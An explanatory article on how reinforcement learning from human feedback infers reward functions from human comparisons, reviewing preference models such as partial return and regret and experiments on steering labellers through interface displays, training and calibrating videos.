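# Steering human feedback toward a preference model: interface design, evidence and ethical limits in reward learning

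## How a reward function is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial system toward a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People look at pairs of examples of the system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm uses their choices to infer a function that scores behaviour, and the system learns to behave in ways that score highly. The inference depends on an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. Researchers who think the usual assumption is wrong have mostly proposed better ones. A newer idea is to keep the assumption and design the labelling screen, the labellers' training or the question so that people's choices fit it.

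Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent moves through a series of states by taking actions, and after each action it receives a reward, a number that can be negative. The reward function assigns these numbers. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over the whole task.

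In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) had people judge the driving of a delivery van in a game where it moves one cell at a time across a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on plain road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game. These numbers make up the reward function, but they don't directly measure how good it is to be in a particular place. The state value measures that. It is the total reward to expect from a state onward, here assuming the best possible driving. A cell beside the destination has a value of 50 because the next move can earn 50. One plain-road cell further back, the value is 49.

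Anyone can write the reward function for a game like this, but there are many tasks for which nobody can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It isn't clear what function of the robot's sensor readings would capture success, and a simple stand-in will often reward behaviour that satisfies no one. RLHF can still be used because it only requires people to recognise a well-scrambled egg when they see one.

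### One comparison from start to finish

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots, and their procedure is still the template. They gave contractors, called labellers, a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then asked them to compare two clips of the agent attempting it. Each clip showed a segment, a stretch of behaviour lasting one to two seconds. The labeller could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that the two could not be compared. Labellers took three to five seconds on average to answer.

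The system stored each answer as a triple containing the first segment, the second segment, and a pair of numbers recording the choice. A preference for the first segment gives (1, 0), a preference for the second gives (0, 1), and a tie gives (0.5, 0.5). The system did not store pairs that the labeller could not compare. The triple does not record why the labeller made the choice or how strongly they felt about it.

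The algorithm fitted a reward function to the stored triples, using a set of neural networks whose outputs it averaged. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise this predicted reward. As the policy improved, the system sent labellers new pairs of clips of its behaviour and added their judgements to the database used for fitting. Fitting, policy training and labelling all ran at the same time. The system chose the pairs on which its networks disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues called this shortcut crude, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

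The method is appealing because it needs little human feedback. The experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of people's time, and labellers gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The fitted reward function supplied the rewards for the rest. A mistake in interpreting the labels can therefore affect the agent's behaviour well beyond the labelled clips, since the policy is trained on the fitted function's rewards throughout.

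### What the fitting step does

Write $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the two segments, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the two numbers that record the choice, and $\hat r$ for a candidate reward function. The algorithm looks for the candidate with the smallest cross-entropy loss over the whole set of labels $D$:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r, D) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)\in D} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

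Here $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ is the probability that a person whose reward function was $\hat r$ would choose the first segment. The numbers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ select the term for the choice the labeller made, so each label adds a penalty that depends on the probability of that choice under $\hat r$. The penalty is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices, taken together, most probable.

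Suppose two segments in the delivery game differ only in that one van passes over a coin, and 73 of 100 labellers prefer that segment. Under the most common assumption about $P$, a difference of 0 in total reward gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the better segment, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. The average loss on these labels is 0.69 for a candidate that assigns a coin a reward of 0, 0.58 for a reward of 1, and 0.86 for a reward of 3. The loss is highest at 3 because that candidate gives only a 5 per cent chance to the choice that 27 labellers made. Minimising the loss therefore gives a reward of 1. The disagreement among the labellers determines the size of the reward, and without it the labels would show only that a coin is worth something.

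Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. They also assumed that a labeller answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious.

### The assumption about the labeller

The loss contains recorded data, the candidate reward function being tested, and $P$. The preference model is the rule that supplies $P$, and the loss can't be minimised until someone chooses one. The data alone can't settle that choice, because they include people's picks but not the reward functions behind them, and different reward functions combined with different preference models can produce the same pick.

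Knox and colleagues illustrated the problem with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car on course for a crash escapes with a scrape. They expected most people to prefer the second. Suppose the algorithm assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. The second clip contains a penalty for touching the wall and the first contains no crash, so the algorithm can fit this preference only by underestimating how bad the scrape is or by penalising the approach itself. The labeller was probably thinking about what would happen after the clip ended, which that preference model leaves out.

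Such a misreading often does little damage in small simulated tasks. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated artificial labels with a rule that scores the quality of decisions, then had an algorithm treat what it learned from them as reward. This changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks. But the error also pushed agents arbitrarily toward ending a task or never ending it, and the researchers warned against concluding that the usual assumption is safe. A mismatch between model and labeller is therefore still worth removing.

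The descriptive approach changes the preference model until it fits how people choose. In a 2022 study of the delivery game, for example, Knox and colleagues taught their subjects the game's rewards before labelling began, so the researchers knew the reward function behind the labels but the learning algorithm did not. They could then test which preference model best predicted people's choices. On 1,812 labels from 50 people, pure guessing has a loss of 0.69. The usual model, which adds up the rewards in each segment, had a loss of 0.62. A model based on regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones, had a loss of 0.57. The regret model is better, but its loss is still nearer to that of guessing than to that of reliable prediction. It corresponds roughly to giving people's actual answers a probability of 57 per cent, against 54 per cent for the usual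 model.

The other approach is prescriptive. Researchers choose a preference model first, then try to get people to answer in line with it. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the interface could influence which they use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026) by showing labellers certain numbers, training them and rewording the question. They gave two reasons for taking a prescriptive approach. First, any descriptive model is imperfect, because people differ and their choices depend on things that are hard to model. Second, another preference model might be a better basis for learning than even a perfectly descriptive one, if it allows a simpler algorithm, needs fewer labels or comes with a mathematical guarantee.

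One worry about the prescriptive approach is that it alters what it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they do not seek to alter the labeller's reward function, only how people use it to produce a preference. This assumes that a settled reward function underlies the labels, which is disputed. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point to behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist as facts about what people value, and who treat them as an indirect way of capturing habits, perceived norms and duties. The delivery game can't settle this dispute, because the experimenters supplied the reward function.

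### Human comparisons in language-model training

In chatbot training, the use that made RLHF famous, the two segments are two responses to the same prompt. The labeller says which is better, often on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" that developers then reduce to a simple choice. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 7* of his RLHF course that when developers first trained language models this way, people were the only source of reliable feedback. Once models of about GPT-4's ability arrived, they could do much of the judging faster and more cheaply. Manning, which publishes Lambert's textbook, gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while labels from a model have little noise but more bias.

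In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Lambert writes that professional workforces still produce the datasets for the most popular language models. A small contract costs about $500,000, and the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. Outside the companies that build the latest models, no one knows how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from other models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, for instance, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", a phrase that would cover both. By Lambert's count, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that the labelling interface is "more of an art than a science", because researchers have hardly studied how small changes to it affect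 the people using it.

The choice of preference model mostly doesn't matter when a language model is trained on comparisons of single responses. The algorithm treats a whole response as one action, so each segment is one step long. Labellers might judge a segment by its reward or by how far the action falls short of the best one. Either way, the algorithm fits one score to each prompt and response, using the same labels and the same loss, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The two readings differ only in how they interpret the score, and Knox and colleagues showed in 2023 that they lead to the same procedure, down to the code.

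That equivalence depends on ignoring everything after the current response. The usual set-up does this by setting the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to zero, which Knox and colleagues called an unexplained decision for systems that hold conversations. In a conversation, each reply affects later turns. If an assistant answers a vague request with a clarifying question, a labeller who considers only what the reply delivers immediately would mark it down, while one who considers where the conversation is heading might mark it up. Learning a reward function for the whole conversation therefore requires knowing which kind of labeller made the comparisons. The same is true for a robot or a delivery van, because each move changes what it can do next.

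Labels of that kind are still rare for language models. Lambert notes that developers normally collect a preference only on the last turn of a conversation, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not know of any wide use in training of preferences over whole multi-turn conversations. They expect steering to become useful for language models as training moves to longer chains of decisions, but they ran their experiments on grid games. Segments in those games usually last three moves, and even at that length the preference models can rank the same two segments differently.

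## The preference models toward which people can be steered

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people toward three preference models, which score a segment by its partial return, its regret or its change in expected return. Each model converts the difference between two segments' scores into a probability of choosing one over the other. This conversion is the same for all three, so the models differ only in how they score segments.

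Let $d$ be the score of segment $\sigma_1$ minus the score of segment $\sigma_2$. The logistic function turns $d$ into the probability that the labeller chooses $\sigma_1$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A difference of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule. It implies that people make more mistakes when two segments have nearly equal scores. Multiplying every reward by 10 would make the choices almost free of error without changing which behaviour is best, so researchers fit the multiplier to the labels before comparing models. They also test a noiseless version, in which the labeller always picks the segment with the better score.

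### Three ways to score a segment

Partial return is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ received over the $n$ moves of a segment:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

It takes no account of where the segment starts or ends.

Regret compares each decision with the best one available. Calculating it requires $V^*(s)$, the value of state $s$ under the best possible behaviour, and $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving as well as possible afterwards.

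$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each decision adds to the sum the expected return lost by not taking the best action, so an optimal decision adds zero. Because less regret is better, the segment's score is its negative regret.

Change in expected return measures how much better or worse off the agent is at the end of a segment than at the start, counting both the rewards it has collected and its prospects:

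$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

Suppose a van stands in a corridor, five cells from a goal that gives 50 points. Each move subtracts 1 point, including the last, so the highest possible score from the start is 45. Entering a coin cell adds 1 point, and the van can collect the same coin repeatedly. In segment A, the van moves three cells away from the goal, collecting a coin in each of the first two. In segment B, it moves three cells toward the goal.

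The partial returns are -1 for A and -3 for B. The partial return model therefore predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 0.88, even though the van is driving the wrong way.

The regret model gives almost the reverse. A's first move earns 0 and takes the van from a cell worth 45 to one worth 44, so its regret is 1. The second move has no regret, because the van can go from one coin cell to the next and back for free, and the new cell is also worth 44. The third move costs 1 and reaches a cell that is again worth 44, so its regret is 1. A's total regret is therefore 2. B's is 0, because every move in it is the best available. From these totals, the model predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 0.12.

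Change in expected return gives the same answer here. A's score is -1 + 44 - 45 = -2. B ends in a cell worth 48, so its score is -3 + 48 - 45 = 0. These scores are the regrets with the sign reversed, as they always are when each action has only one possible outcome. In that case, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for the move plus the value of the next state. When we add up the regrets, the value of each state in the middle of the segment is subtracted for the move that ends there and added for the move that starts there. These values cancel, leaving only the rewards and the values of the first and last states.

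Uncertain outcomes separate the two models. Knox and colleagues used the example of buying a lottery ticket. Say the ticket costs 2 and has a 1 per cent chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy. The change in expected return is 98 for a buyer who wins, -2 for a buyer who loses and 0 for someone who doesn't play. The regret of buying is 1 whether the ticket wins or loses, because the decision was the same. A labeller who follows change in expected return ranks winning above not playing and not playing above losing. A labeller who follows regret ranks not playing above both and is indifferent between the winner and the loser. What separates the scores is luck, meaning how far the outcome beat what the decision could be expected to bring:

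$$\text{change in expected return} = \text{luck} - \text{regret}$$

The winner's 98 is 99 of luck minus 1 of regret. The loser's -2 is -1 of luck minus 1 of regret.

### Which model fits people who have not been steered

The best evidence on how people choose without steering comes from Knox and colleagues' 2022 study of the delivery game. They recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, described the rewards as dollar amounts, let people drive the van on practice maps, then had them play two rounds on the map used for labelling. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one.

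The researchers designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best driving from most cells. This put the regret model at a disadvantage, since it assumes that people can recognise the best decisions, but it still predicted the labels better than the partial return model did. The researchers fitted the reward multiplier separately for each model and tested each model on labels left out of the fitting, so the difference isn't due to a scale that happened to suit one of them.

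A more direct test of what partial return misses used only pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, either -1 or -2. In both groups, the change in state value still predicted people's choices, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). People's choices depended on where a segment started and ended, as well as on the reward the van collected along the way.

The regret model's better description of preferences also helped with learning, mostly when labels were scarce. The researchers divided the 1,812 labels into equal parts and learned a reward function from each part. When the parts held between about 18 and 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. When they held about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though driving was nearly always slightly better under regret. This comparison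 included a second batch of labels that the researchers had collected solely to improve the partial return model's performance. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

Every action in the game had a deterministic outcome, so these labels cannot show whether people follow regret or change in expected return. The 2022 study treated the two measures as versions of one model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later proposed treating them separately.

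### What an algorithm learns from the wrong assumption

If people's preferences tend to follow something like regret, most RLHF systems make the wrong assumption about those preferences. Knox and colleagues worked out in 2023 what the systems learn as a result.

An algorithm that assumes partial return looks for a number to attach to each move, so that the sums over segments explain people's choices. If labellers add up rewards, the numbers it finds are rewards. If labellers follow regret, the sums that explain their choices are sums of negative regret. Each move's number is then its optimal advantage:

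$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage is 0 for the best move in a state and negative for any other. In the corridor, the true reward is 0 for stepping away from the goal onto a coin and -1 for stepping toward the goal. The optimal advantages are reversed, with -1 for stepping away and 0 for stepping toward the goal.

An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards will still behave optimally, because its total reward can never exceed 0 and reaches 0 only if it makes the best move every time. It can also learn faster, because the immediate reward shows which move is best and the agent doesn't have to discover each move's later consequences. In 100 simulated grid tasks, a standard trial-and-error algorithm learned faster from advantages estimated from labels than from the true rewards. This helps explain why systems built on partial return work as well as they do.

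Errors in the estimate cause the trouble. When two segments have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the estimate for every move changes both sums equally, so the labels can't show where zero should be. If the estimate is so high that the van can drive in a loop with a positive total, it will circle forever and never deliver anything. If every loop has a negative total, the van will always try to end the game, even in tasks where the best behaviour is to keep going. In 73 of the 75 simulated runs in which the misreading changed performance, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted whether the misreading helped or hurt. Including segments in which the game ends partway through brings the estimates closer to the right zero but doesn't remove the problem.

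Advantages are also specific to one environment. If a road closes, the rewards for coins and deliveries are still correct, but the old advantages may direct the van toward the closed road. A system that has learned the rewards can plan a new route.

Learning can also fail when the algorithm assumes regret but labellers follow partial return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes an agent that is either in a good state or a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a slightly negative reward, leaving it gives zero, and every action in the bad state gives −1. A labeller who compares single moves by partial return will tend to prefer leaving the good state. An algorithm that assumes regret infers that leaving is the best decision, so the agent moves to the bad state. Picking the more realistic preference model is therefore not enough, because if the algorithm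 assumes regret, the labellers have to be judging decisions.

### Why choose a target that describes people less well

Steering people toward a preference model that fits them less well could be justified if the model is simpler to compute, needs fewer labels or has a theoretical guarantee, but no single model has all three advantages.

Partial return is by far the simplest to compute, since the algorithm only has to add up candidate rewards. Regret depends on the best possible behaviour under the candidate reward function. That behaviour can change each time the fitting step adjusts the candidate, and recomputing it every time would be slow. Knox and colleagues instead prepared a set of policies in advance and estimated state values from whichever of them did best under the current candidate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to contrastive preference learning, which avoids the problem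 by using the regret model to learn a policy directly from labels without fitting a reward function first. They still count the simplicity of partial return, and the amount of research that already builds on it, as reasons to use it.

Learning with the regret model takes fewer labels, at least when labellers follow that model faithfully. Knox and colleagues generated 100 delivery maps, used each preference model to label pairs of segments, and then used the same model to learn from those labels. Regret led to near-optimal driving on more of the maps at every number of labels they tried, with and without random errors in the labels.

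Regret also has a guarantee that partial return lacks, called identifiability. A preference model is identifiable if infinitely many of its labels for every possible pair of segments would always contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues proved that regret is identifiable and gave several cases in which partial return is not.

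In one case, a safe action gives 0, while a risky action has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A labeller who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whatever the prize, so the agent cannot learn from these labels whether to gamble. It can learn this from a labeller who follows regret, who ranks both outcomes of the gamble above safety when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

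Random errors can make partial return work here, because how often people choose one outcome over another gives information about the size of the rewards. They cannot recover the missing constant, however. For segments of equal length, partial return predicts the same labels whether each step toward a destination has a reward of -1 or +1, even though the best policy is to get there quickly in the first case and to stay away in the second.

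When a task's outcomes are certain, only the computational reason favours the less descriptive target, partial return. Regret fits people better and has the guarantee. The choice is harder when outcomes are uncertain. In the gamble, change in expected return ranks the three outcomes in the same order as partial return, so it has the same blind spot. If people naturally judge by how things turned out, steering them toward regret would sacrifice some descriptive accuracy for the guarantee.

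However, the guarantee applies only to labels that come from regret. A labeller who fully understands the question but misjudges which move is best will not produce such labels, so people's beliefs about the task are part of the problem.

### When labellers are wrong about the environment

Marklund and Van Roy illustrated this with a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. In one segment, the robot takes a single step to the left edge, away from the treasure, and in the other it takes two steps toward the treasure. Most people would choose the two steps. But someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would choose the single step because it seems to bring the robot closer to the treasure.

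Both people want the same thing, but one wrongly believes that the grid wraps around. If the algorithm uses the regret model and a grid that doesn't wrap around, it can fit that person's choice only by assigning a large reward to the left edge, which misrepresents their false belief as a goal.

Marklund and Van Roy proposed a model that keeps the two apart. It scores a segment by its bootstrapped return:

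$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

This resembles change in expected return, and the missing start value makes no difference when both segments start in the same place. But $V$ is now the labeller's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The algorithm fits $r$ and $V$ jointly, as separate functions. In the treasure example, the false belief is captured by a high $V$ at the left edge, and the reward function remains correct.

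Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. It assumes that some reward function captures how the labeller ranks endless futures, and that the labeller compares two segments by imagining how each would continue. The labeller must use the same picture of the environment and the agent for both segments, and in that picture the starting point must stop mattering in the long run. Under these assumptions, if a pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all of the labeller's preferences between segments, then $r$ ranks endless futures as the labeller does. Even if the labeller's picture of the future is false, it affects $r$ only by shifting every reward by the same amount. Such a shift is harmless when futures never end, but it caused the trouble in tasks that can stop early.

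The researchers tested the method on simulated labellers in a five-by-five grid. Two labellers wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but only one believed that it could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. That is a lot for 25 cells, and more than eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from all their subjects. The researchers made the test harder by leaving out pairs that ended in the same cell. Learning was faster when they used only those pairs, because the labeller's estimate of the future then cancels out.

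Marklund and Van Roy also worked out which mismatches between labeller and algorithm are safe when labels are unlimited. In the table, "yes" means the algorithm recovers a reward function that matches the labeller's goals, and "no" means it may not. The two regret rows apply when the agent knows how the environment works.

| How the labeller chooses | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
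|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs about the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs about the environment | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The table complicates the case for steering people toward regret. A labeller who follows regret is safe under all of the algorithms if their beliefs are true but under none if their beliefs are false, because each score already mixes the belief with the goal. A labeller who follows partial return brings no beliefs about the future into the label. This is a further argument for partial return in tasks that people don't understand well, if they can be steered toward it. Nobody has tested bootstrapped return as a target, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left for future work.

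### When labellers are wrong about the agent

Labellers can understand the environment and still misjudge what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but could be fatal if it sometimes swerves. Regret measures decisions against perfect driving, so a labeller who follows it will favour the cliff road however well or badly the car drives.

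Their belief-based model replaces the perfect driver with the one the labeller has in mind. If $\pi_b$ is the policy that the labeller expects the agent to follow after training, the score of a segment is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $A^{\pi_b}$ measures how much better or worse an action is than what $\pi_b$ would do on average. If the labeller imagines a perfect agent, this becomes the regret model.

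Dandekar and colleagues then asked what labellers ought to believe. For a fixed set of pairs, each possible way of labelling them leads, after training, to some policy. The ideal beliefs are those that would lead a labeller to give the labels that produce the policy with the most reward. If labels are unlimited and free of error, and the agent can learn any policy, labellers should assume a perfect agent. If the agent has limits that training can't remove, they should take those limits into account. Nobody could calculate the ideal beliefs in a real project, and the researchers offer them only as a standard for measuring error.

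The theory puts a ceiling on what a wrong belief can cost. Suppose the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$. Let $J^*$ be the expected return of the policy trained on ideal labels and $J$ that of the policy trained on the labeller's actual labels. Then

$$J \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 can lower the agent's return by at most 10, and only if it is large enough to make a worse action look best. When there are several misjudgements, $\delta$ is the largest of them, and a finer version of the bound gives less weight to states that the agent seldom visits. The proof assumes labels without random error, segments of a single move and an agent that stores a separate decision for every state. It also assumes that the ideal beliefs are accurate about how the trained agent will perform. The bound grows without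 limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for undiscounted tasks such as the delivery game.

A simulation tested the idea on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth -200. The agent took a random action a fixed share of the time, and simulated labellers made their own assumption about that share. The researchers trained the agent by contrastive preference learning on labels for 100 random trajectories. The table gives the agent's average return.

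| Share of random actions the labeller assumed | Actual share 0 | Actual share 0.1 | Actual share 0.3 | Actual share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | -4.07 | -8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | -4.92 | -10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | -0.88 | -3.70 | -8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | -0.32 | -4.14 | -7.36 |

A true belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent with a share of 0.1, which did better when labellers assumed that it was perfect. For the other two clumsy agents, a true belief raised the result only modestly compared with assuming perfection, by about 1 point at a share of 0.5 and 0.4 points at 0.3, where the margins of error overlap. Wrongly treating a perfect agent as clumsy lowered the result by 4 to 6 points. It would therefore be a mistake, at least on this grid, to tell labellers to assume that agents are clumsy.

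How much these beliefs matter also depends on what the algorithm does with the labels. Contrastive preference learning turns them directly into a policy, so a labeller's overconfidence can send the agent along the cliff road. Marklund and Van Roy proved that if a labeller understands the environment, advantages measured against any imagined agent, good or bad, still rank policies correctly when used as rewards. Given enough labels, a clumsy agent trained by trial and error on such rewards could therefore learn that the cliff road is dangerous, but this training would not correct errors caused by a labeller's false beliefs about the environment.

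### Changing what labellers believe about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with people to test whether beliefs about an agent affect labels. They used videos from a driving simulator and divided participants into three groups. One group first watched a car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The control group saw no video. The first two groups then wrote down which skills the car still needed to learn.

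Each participant compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. One clip in each pair showed a faster maneuver that would be dangerous if the car carried it out badly, and the other showed a slower one that left more room for error. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow driver or waited behind. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed a few to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those for which the person reported extremely high confidence.

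People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash will be more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. The researchers call this a small effect. The videos seem to have changed what people thought of the car. GPT-4 rated each written answer for how safe it made the car sound, and the ratings were lower in the group that saw the crash.

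The experiment shows that a short video can change how people label, but not how far ordinary labellers' beliefs are from the right ones. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so we can't tell whether the crash made people more cautious, the good driving made them bolder, or both. The confidence filter, which the researchers used to remove careless answers, is another weakness. A video could also change how confident people feel, so the filter might keep different kinds of answers in each group. No one trained a car on these labels, so there is no evidence yet that correcting people's beliefs produces better driving.

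Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and showing them clips of its current behaviour as training goes on. This is a kind of steering that could easily be abused. For example, a developer who wanted labellers to favour bolder behaviour could show only clips in which nothing goes wrong. The researchers consider showing clips to be calibration rather than manipulation only if the clips represent how the agent actually behaves, and they recommend sampling them from the current policy without filtering out failures.

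## Showing labellers the model's numbers and training them to use them

Dandekar and colleagues used video clips to change what labellers believed about an agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people make choices based on a goal they already understand. In the display experiment, they showed each segment's partial return or regret on the labelling screen. In the training and transfer experiments, they taught people to work out one of these quantities and base their choices on it.

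### What the experiments have in common

As in the 2022 study, subjects learned a game and its rewards on practice maps, compared segments from a larger map and took a comprehension test. The display and training experiments also used the delivery game and labelling map from that study.

Because the researchers know the rewards, they can measure conformance, meaning how well a target model predicts people's labels. Outside an experiment, nobody can look up labellers' goals, so researchers can't measure conformance this way.

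The researchers randomly assigned each subject to a control group or to one of two steered groups, one for each target model. Moves in these games have deterministic outcomes, so steering people toward the regret model also steers them toward a model based on change in expected return.

One measure of conformance is the cross-entropy loss of the labels under the target model, calculated with the true rewards. The other is noiseless accuracy, the share of labels that match what the model would choose without noise. Noiseless accuracy is easier to interpret, but it counts a mistake on two nearly equal segments as heavily as a mistake on an obvious pair. Labels can also record a tie, so guessing would not score exactly 50 per cent.

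### The display experiment

While learning the game, all three groups saw four numbers on the screen. The "score" was the partial return. The "best possible score from start" was the value of the starting cell, which the researchers explained as the most money the van could have made from there. The "best possible score given your moves" was the score so far plus the value of the cell the van had reached. The "opportunity cost" was the difference between these two best possible scores, which is the regret. The control group had therefore also been shown the regret, and the groups differed only in what stayed on the screen once labelling began.

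In the corridor example, the van collects two coins while driving away from the goal in segment A and drives straight toward the goal in segment B.

| Group | On screen while labelling | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Score | -1 | -3 |
| Regret | Best possible score from start | 45 | 45 |
| Regret | Best possible score given your moves | 43 | 45 |
| Regret | Opportunity cost | 2 | 0 |
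| Control | No numbers | | |

The partial return group also saw the separate rewards that made up the score. Nobody told the subjects to use any of these numbers. All three groups answered "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs of segments. The partial return group had 39 people, the regret group 43 and the control group 42.

The partial return model's noiseless accuracy was 48.6 per cent on the control group's labels and 75.3 per cent on the labels of people who saw the score. The regret model's noiseless accuracy was 55.9 per cent on the control group's labels and 75.8 per cent on the labels of people who saw the opportunity cost. Both models also had lower loss on the steered groups' labels, and all of these differences were statistically significant. However, the groups labelled different pairs, and the steered groups saw more pairs in which one segment ended the game, so differences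 between the pairs may explain some of the gap.

The display also changed what people based their choices on. In the control group, as in 2022, choices depended on both the rewards the van had collected and the change in state value, meaning how promising its position had become. The change in state value had much less influence on people who saw the score, although they had learned the same game and could see the same map.

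Each preference model best fitted the labels of the group steered toward it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that a better understanding of the rewards can't alone explain this, because it should produce labels that fit both models better. They had also excluded people who did badly on the comprehension test, so the remaining subjects already knew the rewards fairly well.

It is harder to say whether the display worked by saving people effort or by hinting at what the researchers wanted. Working out regret means finding the best route from two different cells, while partial return only requires adding three small numbers, so if saved effort were the main cause, the regret display should have had the larger effect. Instead, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for partial return and by 20 for regret, which suggests that people partly took the number as a sign of what they should care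 about. This evidence is weak, because the control group's labels fitted partial return less well to begin with, leaving more room for improvement.

About a quarter of the labels still differed from the target model's preferences, even though labellers could have matched them every time by comparing two numbers on the screen. Some may have chosen the other segment because it looked better to them, while others may have ignored the numbers or clicked carelessly.

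### Why this display cannot be used in practice

The display experiment is a proof of concept, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. The interface can show partial return or regret only if the developer already has the reward function, in which case the developer wouldn't need labels.

Showing labellers the learning algorithm's current estimate of the rewards instead would be circular. If they choose exactly as that estimate predicts, the rewards that best explain their labels are the ones they were shown, whether or not those are correct.

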